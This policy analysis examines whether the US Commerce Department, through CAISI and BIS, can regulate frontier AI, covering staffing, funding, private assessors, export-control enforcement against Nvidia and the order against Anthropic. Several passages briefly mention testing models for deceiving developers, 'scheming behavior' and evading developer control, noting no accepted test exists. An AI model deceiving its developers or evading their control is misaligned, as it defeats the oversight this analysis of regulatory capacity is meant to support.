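Anyone with enough computing power can check much of the GLM-5.2 report by running the public benchmarks on the same weights. UK AISI tested the model's hacking abilities separately. Nobody outside the government and the developer can run such checks on a private review of an unreleased American model. If CAISI approved a model that later caused a disaster, the public would not know whether the testers had missed the danger or their superiors had ignored a warning. Members of Congress who want to give Commerce more power would also have to take its expertise largely on trust.

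Keeping some results secret makes sense, because a detailed report on a jailbreak could help attackers, and developers will share less if their trade secrets might leak. These reasons don't apply to a short statement of which model CAISI tested, when, for what kinds of risk and with what overall conclusion. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already publishes results of this kind from its crash tests of cars.

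Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that officials could now change or bury findings that the industry dislikes. Others hope the connection will bring the center more attention and money. Findings would be harder to bury if the center published a report on every model it tests.

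### BIS, the NSA and the Energy Department

Unlike CAISI, BIS has the legal power to stop a company and long experience using it. Its staff grant licenses, write export rules and enforce them. But BIS relies on CAISI for technical judgment of AI models, as Kessler's testimony in July showed.

The June order also shows that experience with export rules does not carry over easily to AI. Unless the aim was a complete shutdown, an official who knew how these services work would probably have foreseen that restricting access by nationality would shut out American customers too.

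Commerce has testers in one bureau and enforcers in another, and they did not work together well in June. The new under secretary in the FRONTIER Act could combine testing and enforcement skills in one office. But the July text doesn't require that office to consult CAISI, so it might start without either skill.

The NSA is the strongest of these agencies on hacking. Budd calls its expertise world-class, and its staff can draw on secret knowledge of how foreign governments attack computer networks. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations. These are good reasons to have the NSA run the classified hacking tests under the June 2 order, but some officials believe the order gives a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to people who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*.

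The NSA's skills are less obviously suited to the other dangers. An agency that intercepts communications has no particular reason to know whether a model could help someone grow a virus or would deceive its developer. It also has little experience regulating commercial products. Outside scrutiny would be even weaker, because the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments, even with developers and researchers.

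The Energy Department has weapons scientists and supercomputers in its laboratories. It also has an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing, according to Transformer, and some House members have discussed moving CAISI there. The department has more regulatory experience than the NSA because it sets efficiency standards for products such as electric motors, but those standards can take years to write and rarely involve an emergency. Its laboratories would be most useful for judging whether a model's answers about weapons are correct, which CAISI's published tests do not always check. CAISI's biology benchmark, for example, measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct.

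### Is the department to blame?

Defenders of Commerce can argue that CAISI is small because politicians chose to keep it small, and that a department need not be ignorant about AI. They are largely right about funding. The UK AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, although it also belongs to a ministry that promotes AI and has no more legal power. An independent agency would usually depend for its funding on the same Congress that has held CAISI at $10 million for three years.

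Britain's experience also suggests that being close to politicians can help. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Transformer finds that the institute has more influence across its government than CAISI has in Washington, even though neither body can order a company to do anything.

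The reply is weaker on appointments. The White House could remove Burns within days because CAISI's director has no fixed term or protection from dismissal. Officials could order CAISI to stop most of its publications because no statute requires it to publish. Commerce could remove details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website in May without explanation. A different administration might have chosen differently. But an agency under a political appointee is easier to disrupt in this way, and a regulator that has to judge the same companies for years would suffer more from it than a small research office does.

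Congress could reduce the problem without moving CAISI. H.R. 9363 would establish the center in law, making it harder to abolish and perhaps attracting more applicants. Congress could also require the center to publish a summary of each evaluation and give its director a fixed term. Both changes would cost almost nothing. Funding alone, even at $100 million a year, would not stop the White House from dismissing the next director after four days.

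## Can a department acquire or borrow the expertise it lacks?

Supporters of a regulator in Commerce can reply that an agency gains expertise once it has authority. Few specialists want to join an office that only gives advice, but more might join one that decides whether a model stays on the market. Political scientists who modeled a version of this argument found that authority encourages officials to learn, but only if those officials also expect to keep their jobs.

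### Why officials bother to learn

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) models a legislature and an official over two periods. Some officials, the zealots, care which policies the government adopts, while the rest, the slackers, care only about pay. The legislature sets the official's discretion, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's default. The official then decides whether to become an expert, which takes effort but makes the results of each policy easier to foresee. After the first period, the official can leave for a better-paid job or try to stay, and the legislature can give more discretion to an official who has become an expert.

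Slackers never learn, because expertise earns them nothing and they plan to leave. In slightly simplified notation, a zealot learns if

(1 − pz)A + p(B − G) ≥ c

Here c is the cost of learning, p is the chance that an official who wants to stay can do so, and z is the share of zealots among recruits. A and B both measure a zealot's gain over making uninformed decisions as a beginner. A is the gain from making informed decisions with a beginner's discretion, and B is the gain from making them with an experienced official's wider discretion. G is the pay the official gives up by staying. The share of zealots matters because an official minds leaving less if the successor will probably care about policy too and do the learning instead.

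Suppose learning costs an official the equivalent of $80,000, half of recruits are zealots, and A is worth $40,000.

| Situation | p | B | G | Left side | Does the zealot learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure job, real authority, small pay gap | 0.9 | $110,000 | $20,000 | $103,000 | Yes |
| Insecure job | 0.5 | $110,000 | $20,000 | $75,000 | No |
| Superiors often ignore the official's advice | 0.9 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $58,000 | No |
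| Large pay gap | 0.9 | $110,000 | $60,000 | $67,000 | No |

CAISI arguably had all three problems in 2026. More authority can make up for some job insecurity. In the second row, the official would learn if B rose to $120,000, but if the chance of staying fell to 20%, B would have to reach $240,000. The reply that expertise follows authority is therefore about half right, and it is weakest for an agency whose leaders keep changing.

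In the model, only people with strong views about policy learn and stay, so Congress cannot get neutral experts, and policy drifts somewhat towards what the experts want. In AI, the officials who stay might be people who fear a catastrophe, or people who want American companies to beat Chinese ones. An administration that screens out applicants with strong views will also lose many who would have become experts. If the experts' aims are too far from those of Congress, Congress does better to give them no discretion and go without their expertise.

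This is a theory, and it covers only skills worth more inside the agency than outside. Writing a threshold that survives a court challenge and knowing which developer's reports to doubt are such skills, but breaking a model's safeguards is not, because laboratories pay well for it. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extend this kind of analysis to pay and promotion, and find that an agency whose experts have little value to private employers needs quite different personnel policies from one whose experts are in demand. An AI regulator would employ both kinds of experts, so it would need secure careers for its rule writers and competitive pay for its testers.

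### Pay, fees and appropriations

Most federal professionals are paid on the General Schedule, which caps salaries at about $197,000 in 2026. Leading AI laboratories often pay experienced researchers several times as much, partly in shares. NIST has a special power to hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules.

The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, would have removed that cap and let CAISI pay specialists up to the vice president's official salary, about $292,000. This would nearly halve the annual pay cut for someone with an outside offer of $400,000, from $203,000 to $108,000, but would make little difference to someone with an offer of $2 million. The higher limit would therefore help most in hiring engineers and testers early in their careers.

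| | June draft, for CAISI | July FRONTIER Act, for the new under secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized funding | $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 | None |
| Fees | From IVOs and from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up to the cost of CAISI's work | From large developers, to cover the cost of registering them |
| Hiring | Outside the normal rules, with higher pay | No special power |
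| Power to halt a model | None | The secretary's emergency orders |

The July text provides the authority that the June draft largely lacked, but none of the money that draft offered. Judging by the model, a regulator seems to need both. Under the July text, the under secretary would have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, using whatever staff and money the secretary could spare from elsewhere in the department.

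The June draft had its own serious weakness, because the section that established CAISI and provided its funding and hiring powers would have expired three years after enactment. If the draft had become law in January 2027, a specialist who joined in January 2029 could have counted on only a year in the job. Higher pay narrows the gap G in the model, but an expiry date lowers p, the chance of staying.

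An authorization also only sets a limit on spending, and Congress must still appropriate the money in a separate law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal 2024, but Congress provided about $9.1 billion. Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026, but according to Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026), budget talks were still deadlocked on November 20, three weeks before the deadline to avoid a shutdown. If Congress passes another stopgap funding bill, agencies will usually have to keep to last year's funding level and postpone new programs.

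Fees would avoid much of this uncertainty. Under the June draft, CAISI could have spent its fee income without waiting for an appropriation. Five companies could cover the $100 million by paying $20 million each, which is about 0.6% of the annual AI spending of the smallest developer that counts as "very large" under the July text. Collection would be delayed because CAISI would first have to set the fees by regulation, with public comment. Fees can also give companies some leverage over the agency that collects them. The Food and Drug Administration has collected fees from drug makers since 1992, and it negotiates its review deadlines with them whenever the program is up for renewal.

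Trahan's November revision does not seem to have fixed the July text. Lau and colleagues describe the narrower override of state law, broader incident reporting, and new disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors. They mention no funding or hiring powers, though the bill text was still unreleased in late November. If the final text also provides no funding, the office would have more work than under the July version and the same lack of resources. The sponsors could fix this quickly by copying the June provisions without the expiry date.

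### Private assessors

The FRONTIER and MONITOR acts would both avoid part of the hiring problem by relying on IVOs. A private firm can pay salaries much closer to an AI laboratory's and recruit in weeks. It can also hire foreign specialists, whom federal agencies generally cannot employ as ordinary civil servants. The House's July text lets an IVO subcontract part of an assessment, for example to a biosecurity laboratory, as long as it remains responsible for the result. The September accord may also help the auditing market develop, because its signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. Some audit firms could then have a year or more of practice before Commerce issues any licenses.

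But experts are scarce, so an assessor who joins an IVO is one fewer available to CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that this private industry would have to start from scratch to serve roughly five frontier laboratories, and that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. Independent assessors are also hard to find, because the people who best understand how laboratories train and test models have often learned it by working at one.

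An assessor with so few clients also depends heavily on each of them. If three IVOs shared five developers, losing one client would cost an IVO half or all of its income from this work. For the yearly compliance audits of large developers, the July text bars payment that depends on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the under secretary. Rules like these prevent bribes, but an assessor will still want to be hired again.

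Credit ratings show how badly borrowing expertise can go. US financial regulators relied for decades on ratings from a few approved agencies, whose fees came from the companies selling the securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up after the 2008 crash, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. The fees were part of the problem, but the agencies' models also greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country, and regulators who relied on the ratings were in a poor position to notice the error.

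An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a partial remedy. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Congress could do something similar by having the under secretary, instead of the developers, choose the IVOs and pay them from pooled fees.

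Rechecking requires a regulator with some expertise. An under secretary who couldn't assess a model would have to rely on an IVO to say whether its own methods still worked and who was to blame if a verified model proved too dangerous. Outsiders could give only limited help because, according to PolicyRisk, the bill would exempt assessment reports from public records requests. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of leaving too much technical checking to others.

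The checking would be manageable. Five developers with two reports each would produce ten reports a year, and CAISI took a week to produce a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. A modest team could repeat the most important tests behind several of the reports. But if the government can repeat that many, it could perhaps do most of the original testing too, which strengthens the institute's argument. IVOs seem most useful for slow work inside a company, such as reviewing its internal controls, and for extra capacity when several models arrive at once. They are a poor substitute for government testers in weapons work, where a private firm would first need security clearances.

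### Borrowing from other agencies

Commerce can also borrow people who already work for the government or hold clearances. In November 2024, without needing a new law, the AI Safety Institute formed a task force on national security testing with several departments and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets agencies take staff from universities, some nonprofits and federally funded laboratories for two years, extendable to four, but it does not cover employees of AI companies. The July text's expert panels would also provide advice, but only on IVO licenses.

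No single institution has all the expertise a department would need to borrow. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department test for loss of control, "scheming behavior", threats to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties and competition. A weapons laboratory has no special knowledge of civil liberties or competition. Commerce would probably need to combine findings from NSA hackers, national laboratory biologists and its own staff.

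Borrowed experts are more useful for a defined task, such as checking whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, than for building a regulator. A scientist on a two-year loan has little reason to master Commerce's rules, and takes whatever they do learn with them when the loan ends. In the model's terms, p is close to zero by design. The home agency may also want its people back during an emergency, when Commerce needs them most. Outside panelists can have conflicts of interest, as Paul Christiano's withdrawal from all of CAISI's model evaluations shows.

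Working with intelligence agencies also brings secrecy. A developer without access to the classified benchmarks in the June 2 executive order cannot predict whether the government's voluntary reviews will cover its model, and an IVO without clearances cannot compare its own tests with the official ones. Researchers outside government have found faulty questions in many public benchmarks, but they can't check classified ones. Secrecy hurts recruitment too, since many scientists want to publish their work.

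Borrowing expertise can also leave the government more dependent on the companies it oversees. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the White House asked frontier laboratories for comments on its draft framework for reviews, while no version was available to the public. The laboratories know the technology well, but independent specialists might have noticed where the laboratories' advice served their own interests.

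Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that because the framework was still secret in October, outsiders could not tell whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose early access to American models, and CAISI would lose the help of a much larger partner. The administration could answer this question in a sentence without revealing anything about the tests.

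### What money can fix quickly

If Congress added the June draft's funding and hiring powers to the FRONTIER Act, and the result became law on April 1, 2027, with the money already appropriated, Commerce could rent more computing power within weeks. It could also hire contractors to build tests. With $100 million a year, it could employ 125 people, about as many as the EU AI Office has now, at a full cost of $400,000 each and have $50 million left for everything else.

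Federal hiring takes about 100 days on average, so the first recruits might start around July 10. The three sets of rules would be due on September 28, which would give the recruits 80 days, including time for public comment. Special hiring powers could save some weeks, but the office would probably still have to write its first rules before it had most of its staff, and those rules would determine which private assessors get licenses. Congress could reduce the problem by funding CAISI now, before passing a larger bill, and by requiring the under secretary to use CAISI's testers.

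Other gaps would take years to close. New staff may wait months for security clearances, and officials learn to run a licensing system or defend an emergency order mostly by doing it. For some dangers, nobody has enough expertise for a department to hire or borrow. There is no generally accepted test of whether a model would evade its developer's control, and as Nat Purser of AVERI told the Associated Press, oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. More research money should help, but a regulator will probably have to make some decisions before reliable tests exist. Those decisions will depend on the judgment of its senior officials, who can develop it only if they stay long enough to see how their earlier decisions turned out.

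## Does Commerce's duty to promote industry weaken its oversight?

A regulator with plenty of experts can still be lenient toward an industry that its department exists to help. Commerce's 1903 founding law, still in the U.S. Code (2022), directs the department to "foster, promote, and develop" commerce, mining, manufacturing and fishing. The same sentence lets Congress add other duties, and Congress has since added export control. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce a dual mandate over AI, meaning a legal duty both to promote the industry and to regulate it. The 1903 law has no rule for which duty comes first when the two conflict.

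Within Commerce, NIST has little experience compelling companies to act. Its standards are voluntary, and it relies on companies to share information willingly. A regulator has to demand records that a company would rather withhold, and its findings must hold up in court. BIS does this kind of work routinely, so the department has experience with coercion, but the department's model testers follow NIST's voluntary approach.

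### CAISI's new name and aims

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He also said that CAISI would keep AI systems secure to national security standards. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory.

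Under the statement, CAISI's tasks included helping companies develop voluntary standards, signing voluntary testing agreements, and evaluating American and foreign models for "demonstrable risks". CAISI would also represent the United States abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

Carvao later argued that the new name marked a shift from reducing long-term risks to innovation, speed and global competition. That is a fair reading of the stated aims, but the testing continued, and the number of leading developers with CAISI agreements rose from two to five. CAISI's task of resisting foreign regulation is more troubling. If CAISI published a serious flaw it had found in an American model, the European Commission might use the finding to restrict the model. CAISI's staff could argue that such a restriction was necessary,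 but they would have a reason to hesitate before publishing.

### What the government gains when the industry grows

Commerce runs much of the government's industrial policy for AI, using subsidies, investment and trade policy to build up chosen industries. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor factories and $11 billion for research. By mid-July 2026 the department had awarded 24 companies about $31.7 billion in direct funding for 49 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit for Congress. The offices that manage this money are part of NIST. NIST's director is also CAISI's acting director, so one official oversees both the subsidies for chip factories and the tests of the models those chips run. Officials who have spent billions on factories have a political interest in strong demand for chips.

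The government also owns shares in Intel. It bought just under 10% of the company in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, and The National's *What's inside the Trump administration's $27bn portfolio?* (2026) reports that $5.7 billion of this came from unused CHIPS grants. The stake peaked at $61 billion and was later worth about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. At $41 billion, a 1% fall in Intel's share price costs the government about $410 million on paper, roughly 40 times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

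Commerce holds 17 of the government's stakes in companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*. It may acquire more under plans from July 2026, described in NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, to give chip companies $874 million in return for a minority stake in each. These companies work on chips, memory and optical links, so an order halting a frontier model would hurt them only indirectly, by reducing demand for their products.

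The American AI Exports Program gives Commerce a more direct interest in frontier models. Groups of companies propose "full-stack" packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications to sell abroad. The International Trade Administration (2026), the Commerce bureau that promotes exports, had received 78 applications by July, and the secretary decides which ones to designate. A designated package may get priority in government advocacy and export license review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Suppose a secretary designated a package, American officials helped sell it to foreign governments, and an IVO then reported that its model could help make a biological weapon. The same secretary would have to decide whether to halt a product he had endorsed.

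Chip sales to China could also bring in revenue. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips there. On January 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of license applications. According to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*, the chips go from Taiwan to the United States for inspection, and the government charges a 25% duty there before they go on to China. Asianet Newsable's *Elizabeth Warren Demands Nvidia CEO Testify* explains that this lets the government treat its share as an import tariff, because the law bars taxes on exports.

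Lau and colleagues report that by May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If the 25% duty applied to all the approved chips, at an assumed $25,000 each, it would raise $5.5 billion. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, so the government has probably collected very little. The money would go to the federal government as a whole, but an administration that earns 25% of each sale still has a reason to approve more sales.

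### How promotion could weaken regulation

Regulatory capture is a steady shift in regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry. It can happen at any agency, but a duty to promote the industry could add to the risk through the mechanisms below, each of which would leave different evidence.

| Mechanism | How it would weaken oversight | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders put growth first | The secretary delays or softens a restriction that others recommend | Records of officials rejecting a restriction for commercial reasons |
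| The agency depends on companies for information | Officials accept claims they cannot check | A false or incomplete claim that changed a decision |
| Staff move between the agency and the industry | Officials go easy on former or future employers | Milder decisions by officials with industry ties than by their colleagues |
| The government has money in a company | Officials spare the company to protect the investment | Lighter treatment than similar companies get for similar conduct |

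The fullest evidence comes from the enforcement of chip export controls. Nvidia is the most important American supplier to the companies that build the leading frontier models, though it does not build them itself. Its case shows how Commerce behaves when a restriction would hurt a national champion.

### Megaspeed and the order of priorities

BIS began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, was sending restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed, which had bought billions of dollars' worth of the chips, denies wrongdoing.

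In late summer 2025, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask about the investigation. In the following weeks, BIS staff had to send any requests to Nvidia through Kessler or get his approval first, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by Hindustan Times in *Nvidia's top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers' grilling on compliance*. It is unclear whether Teter asked for anything specific. The Justice Department took over the case late that year.

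Commerce could also have put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a license to buy certain American technology. CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that his department, the Defense and State departments and the US Trade Representative had favored this for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Mint's *Jensen Huang spy scandal puts Howard Lutnick in focus* cites an Axios report that Lutnick repeatedly resisted acting against the company. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, and Commerce listed it 17 months later, on November 23, 2026.

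Commerce says that it followed proper procedure and that BIS helped discover and investigate chip smuggling, including in this case. The department may also have had reasons unrelated to protecting Nvidia. Prosecutors sometimes want regulators to wait to avoid alerting a suspect. The department also added no companies to the Entity List between October 2025 and mid-November 2026, according to CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips*. That looks more like a general policy, perhaps to avoid provoking China during trade talks, than a favor to one company.

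The Megaspeed delay is still the best evidence that Commerce puts commercial or diplomatic goals ahead of security, because officials in the same administration wanted to act and Commerce did not. But Bessent and Lutnick are rivals, and no public document gives Commerce's reasons. The H200 licenses are harder to judge because they carried out a policy the president had announced. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, describes the January rule as a step towards a more "industry-friendly" system. The deeper problem, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), is that the government has not said what the controls should ultimately achieve. Without a stated goal, it is hard to tell lax enforcement from a deliberate change of policy.

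Congress began questioning the people involved on December 1, when leaders of two House committees questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, under oath for nearly 12 hours. Huang had already admitted a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Under questioning, he conceded that some American AI chips had reached China in breach of the rules, after previously denying it. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that he did not specifically say the chips were Nvidia's, though other accounts of the session say he did. He also said the White House had solicited a donation from Nvidia, reportedly $25 million, for its new ballroom.

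Teter followed on December 2. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance, according to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026). Huang then testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. Its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Commerce of clearing Nvidia's exports instead of enforcing the law, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

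These sessions revealed more about Nvidia than about Commerce. Lutnick is due before the Senate committee on December 17. Fakti.bg's *Lutnick to Face Tough Questioning over Nvidia* reports that he withdrew from an earlier public hearing and offered a private interview, then said he was willing to appear in public, and that the committee has approved a subpoena in case he does not come. Senators could learn most by asking whether and when his staff recommended listing Megaspeed, and what he wrote in reply.

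### Depending on companies for information

Nvidia's dealings with Congress show how much a company's claims can affect legislation. According to a Semafor report summarized in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Nvidia told congressional staff in 2025 that a proposed requirement to track the location of its chips would take entirely new technology. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require customers to use software that tracks its chips. It may have solved a hard problem in the meantime, but former staffers said that most congressional aides lacked the background to challenge its claims, and that several bills became weaker as a result.

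Freedom Bunker also cites Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia's disclosure to the government understated Megaspeed sales by about 50,000 chips. If that is right, BIS was working from an incomplete account of the company it was investigating. It is not yet clear whether the gap changed any decision.

Nvidia also helped shape the terms of its own licenses. Officials wanted sellers of H200s to vet any customer buying more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia pushed for a threshold in the tens of thousands. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reports that Nvidia had still not accepted the draft conditions in February. BIS replies that agencies routinely discuss license conditions with companies and that four departments approve the final versions. That defense is reasonable, because a condition that no seller can meet would in effect ban sales.

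An AI regulator would depend on companies at least as much, because a developer knows far more about its unreleased model than anyone in the government. An independent agency would too, but Commerce officials who want a company's exports to grow have less reason to doubt what it tells them. The best protection is to test models directly, as CAISI did when it found that Z.ai had overstated its model's coding ability.

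### Staff and investments

People often move between government and industry in AI policy, but the best-known cases at CAISI don't show that such moves led to leniency. Paul Christiano has withdrawn from model evaluations, and Collin Burns left within days. To find a pattern, researchers would have to compare the decisions of officials who later joined developers with those of officials who did not, and CAISI has published too few decisions for that. Excluding everyone with industry experience would deprive the center of many of the people it most needs.

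In one clear case, Commerce gave up a means of holding a company to its promises. Intel's original subsidy agreements set milestones for its factories, and missing one could cost it money. When the government took a stake in Intel in 2025, Commerce removed the milestones the company had not yet met, GAO found. Intel's six projects now count as complete once it has spent $7.865 billion, the size of the award, on eligible costs. Two other companies changed the dates in their schedules but still have milestones to meet.

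Commerce gave up these conditions in exchange for shares that have since gained tens of billions of dollars in value, so taxpayers may have gotten a good deal. The conditions were part of a subsidy contract, not a safety rule, but the trade shows that the department will weaken its control over a company in exchange for a share in that company's success. Published accounts of the government's portfolio describe chip, mineral, energy and quantum computing companies rather than frontier developers. If Commerce bought part of an AI laboratory, outsiders could compare how it treated that laboratory with how it treated other laboratories.

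Lutnick's family has its own financial interests in AI. His sons run Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment bank he used to lead, which reported holding $652 million of Nvidia shares in September 2025 and about half as many shares by the following March. The bank says most of these holdings came from routine client transactions. NDTV Profit's *Not Just Jensen Huang* reports that CNBC found nothing to suggest the holdings influenced Lutnick's decisions. A related company, Newmark, arranges leases for AI data centers, and 25 Democrats asked Commerce's inspector general in December 2025 to review Lutnick's promotion of such projects, according to Common Dreams' *Dems Call to Investigate Commerce Secretary Boosting AI Data Centers*. These are legitimate questions about Lutnick, but they are weak evidence about the department, because a new secretary would end this conflict of interest and still have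 the duty to promote industry.

### The case for a promoting department

Defenders of Commerce can argue that promotion makes it a better regulator. Its officials know the companies, their suppliers and their customers. They can also withhold benefits. For example, before designating an export package, the secretary could require the developer to let CAISI test the model and to fix any problems it finds. Most regulators can only threaten a penalty, which may take years of litigation to collect.

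This leverage works only if officials are prepared to lose a sale. Commerce had been issuing Nvidia's export licenses for years, but the company announced its chip tracking and a new chief compliance officer in late November, the day before Huang appeared before Congress. Outsiders also can't easily see leverage over future favors, so officials could use it to make a company safer or to punish one they dislike.

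Safety can also help exports. In an International Trade Administration announcement, Under Secretary William Kimmitt invites companies to deliver "secure, scalable AI systems to trusted partners". A foreign bank or hospital may well pay more for a model that a respected government laboratory has tested, which would give Commerce a commercial reason to fund good tests.

But the two goals overlap only partly. Buyers care about flaws that would hurt them, such as leaks of their data. A bank has much less reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from making a deadly virus, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. The commercial argument is therefore stronger for security testing than for preventing catastrophes.

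The duty to promote industry also gives Commerce more reason to publish some results than others. Reporting a weakness in a Chinese model may help American sales, while reporting one in an American model may hurt them. CAISI has published detailed reports on Chinese models and very little on American ones, which fits this concern, but the confidentiality that American developers expect is a simpler explanation.

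### Does the order against Anthropic refute the objection?

The June 2026 order that forced Anthropic's models offline is the strongest evidence against the critics' view. Commerce imposed large costs on a leading American company within three days of a release, which disproves the claim that a department that promotes an industry will never restrict its leading companies.

But parts of the administration already wanted to punish Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had blacklisted the company, celebrated the order and wrote that "every passing day proves why that was the right move", as quoted by Rozenshtein. Commerce took three days to act against Anthropic, but well over a year to list Megaspeed, a suspected smuggler that was a major customer of a company in favor with the administration. The two cases differ in too many ways to prove a double standard, since a jailbreak can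 spread quickly and Megaspeed was under criminal investigation. Still, the contrast is what one would expect if political standing affected how fast the department moves.

The government's treatment of OpenAI is some evidence against that explanation. The government had not blacklisted OpenAI, yet the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the order against Anthropic. This suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general. But it shows little about Commerce, because the request came from the White House and had no legal force.

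The timing of Commerce's decisions also counts against the 1903 duty as the main explanation. The department wrote export controls on model weights under President Biden, dropped them under President Trump, and then used export law against Anthropic 13 months later. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the events of June as a sudden shift from fostering AI to restricting it on national security grounds. The priorities of the president and his senior officials can explain these reversals, but the statute cannot, because it stayed the same throughout.

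The H200 decision fits this pattern. Trump announced it, and BIS issued the rule 36 days later. Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025) reports that he was persuaded partly by the view that selling the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered systems of comparable performance. Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* emphasizes the hope of winning market share in China. A secretary in any department would have found it hard to refuse the president on either the security argument or the commercial one.

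On this evidence, political control of Commerce matters more than its duty to promote industry, and political control can lead to too much restriction as well as too little. The duty still matters because it gives a secretary who wants to protect a company subsidies and export programs to do it with, and a respectable legal reason. If someone challenged the secretary for leaving a dangerous model on the market, government lawyers could cite the department's duty to develop American commerce. Congress could limit that defense by barring the secretary, in an AI law, from weighing export sales or the value of government investments when deciding whether to halt a model.

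### Laxity and favoritism

Members of both parties accuse Commerce of being too lax, mostly over chip exports. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the H200 licensing records, and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren had demanded a pause in Nvidia's licenses for China as early as March. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CBS News that the real scandal was the lack of enforcement.

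Others fear that the department will favor well-connected companies and be harsh or indifferent towards the rest. Shortly before the June order, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked that any government power to block models come with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Five U.S. senators pointed out in August that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated the end of the order outside public view. Access to officials is also uneven. Huang has said that when they first spoke, Lutnick called both him and Nvidia a "national treasure" and told him to call whenever he needed to reach the president, an offer a small start-up is unlikely to get.

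The remedies for these problems can conflict. If the main danger is lax oversight, Congress might give the secretary broad power to act quickly on limited evidence. But broad power also makes it easier to single out a company, as Anthropic believes happened in June. Published thresholds that apply to every developer, and deadlines for answering a referral, would leave the secretary less room to ignore a danger or target a particular company.

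Few lawmakers have concluded from the Nvidia affair that Commerce is the wrong home for AI oversight. Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which relies on a Commerce regulator, the same day the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang. The AI OVERWATCH Act, however, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and let Congress block licenses, much as it can with arms sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Lawmakers may therefore give Commerce more discretion over models while taking away its discretion over chips.

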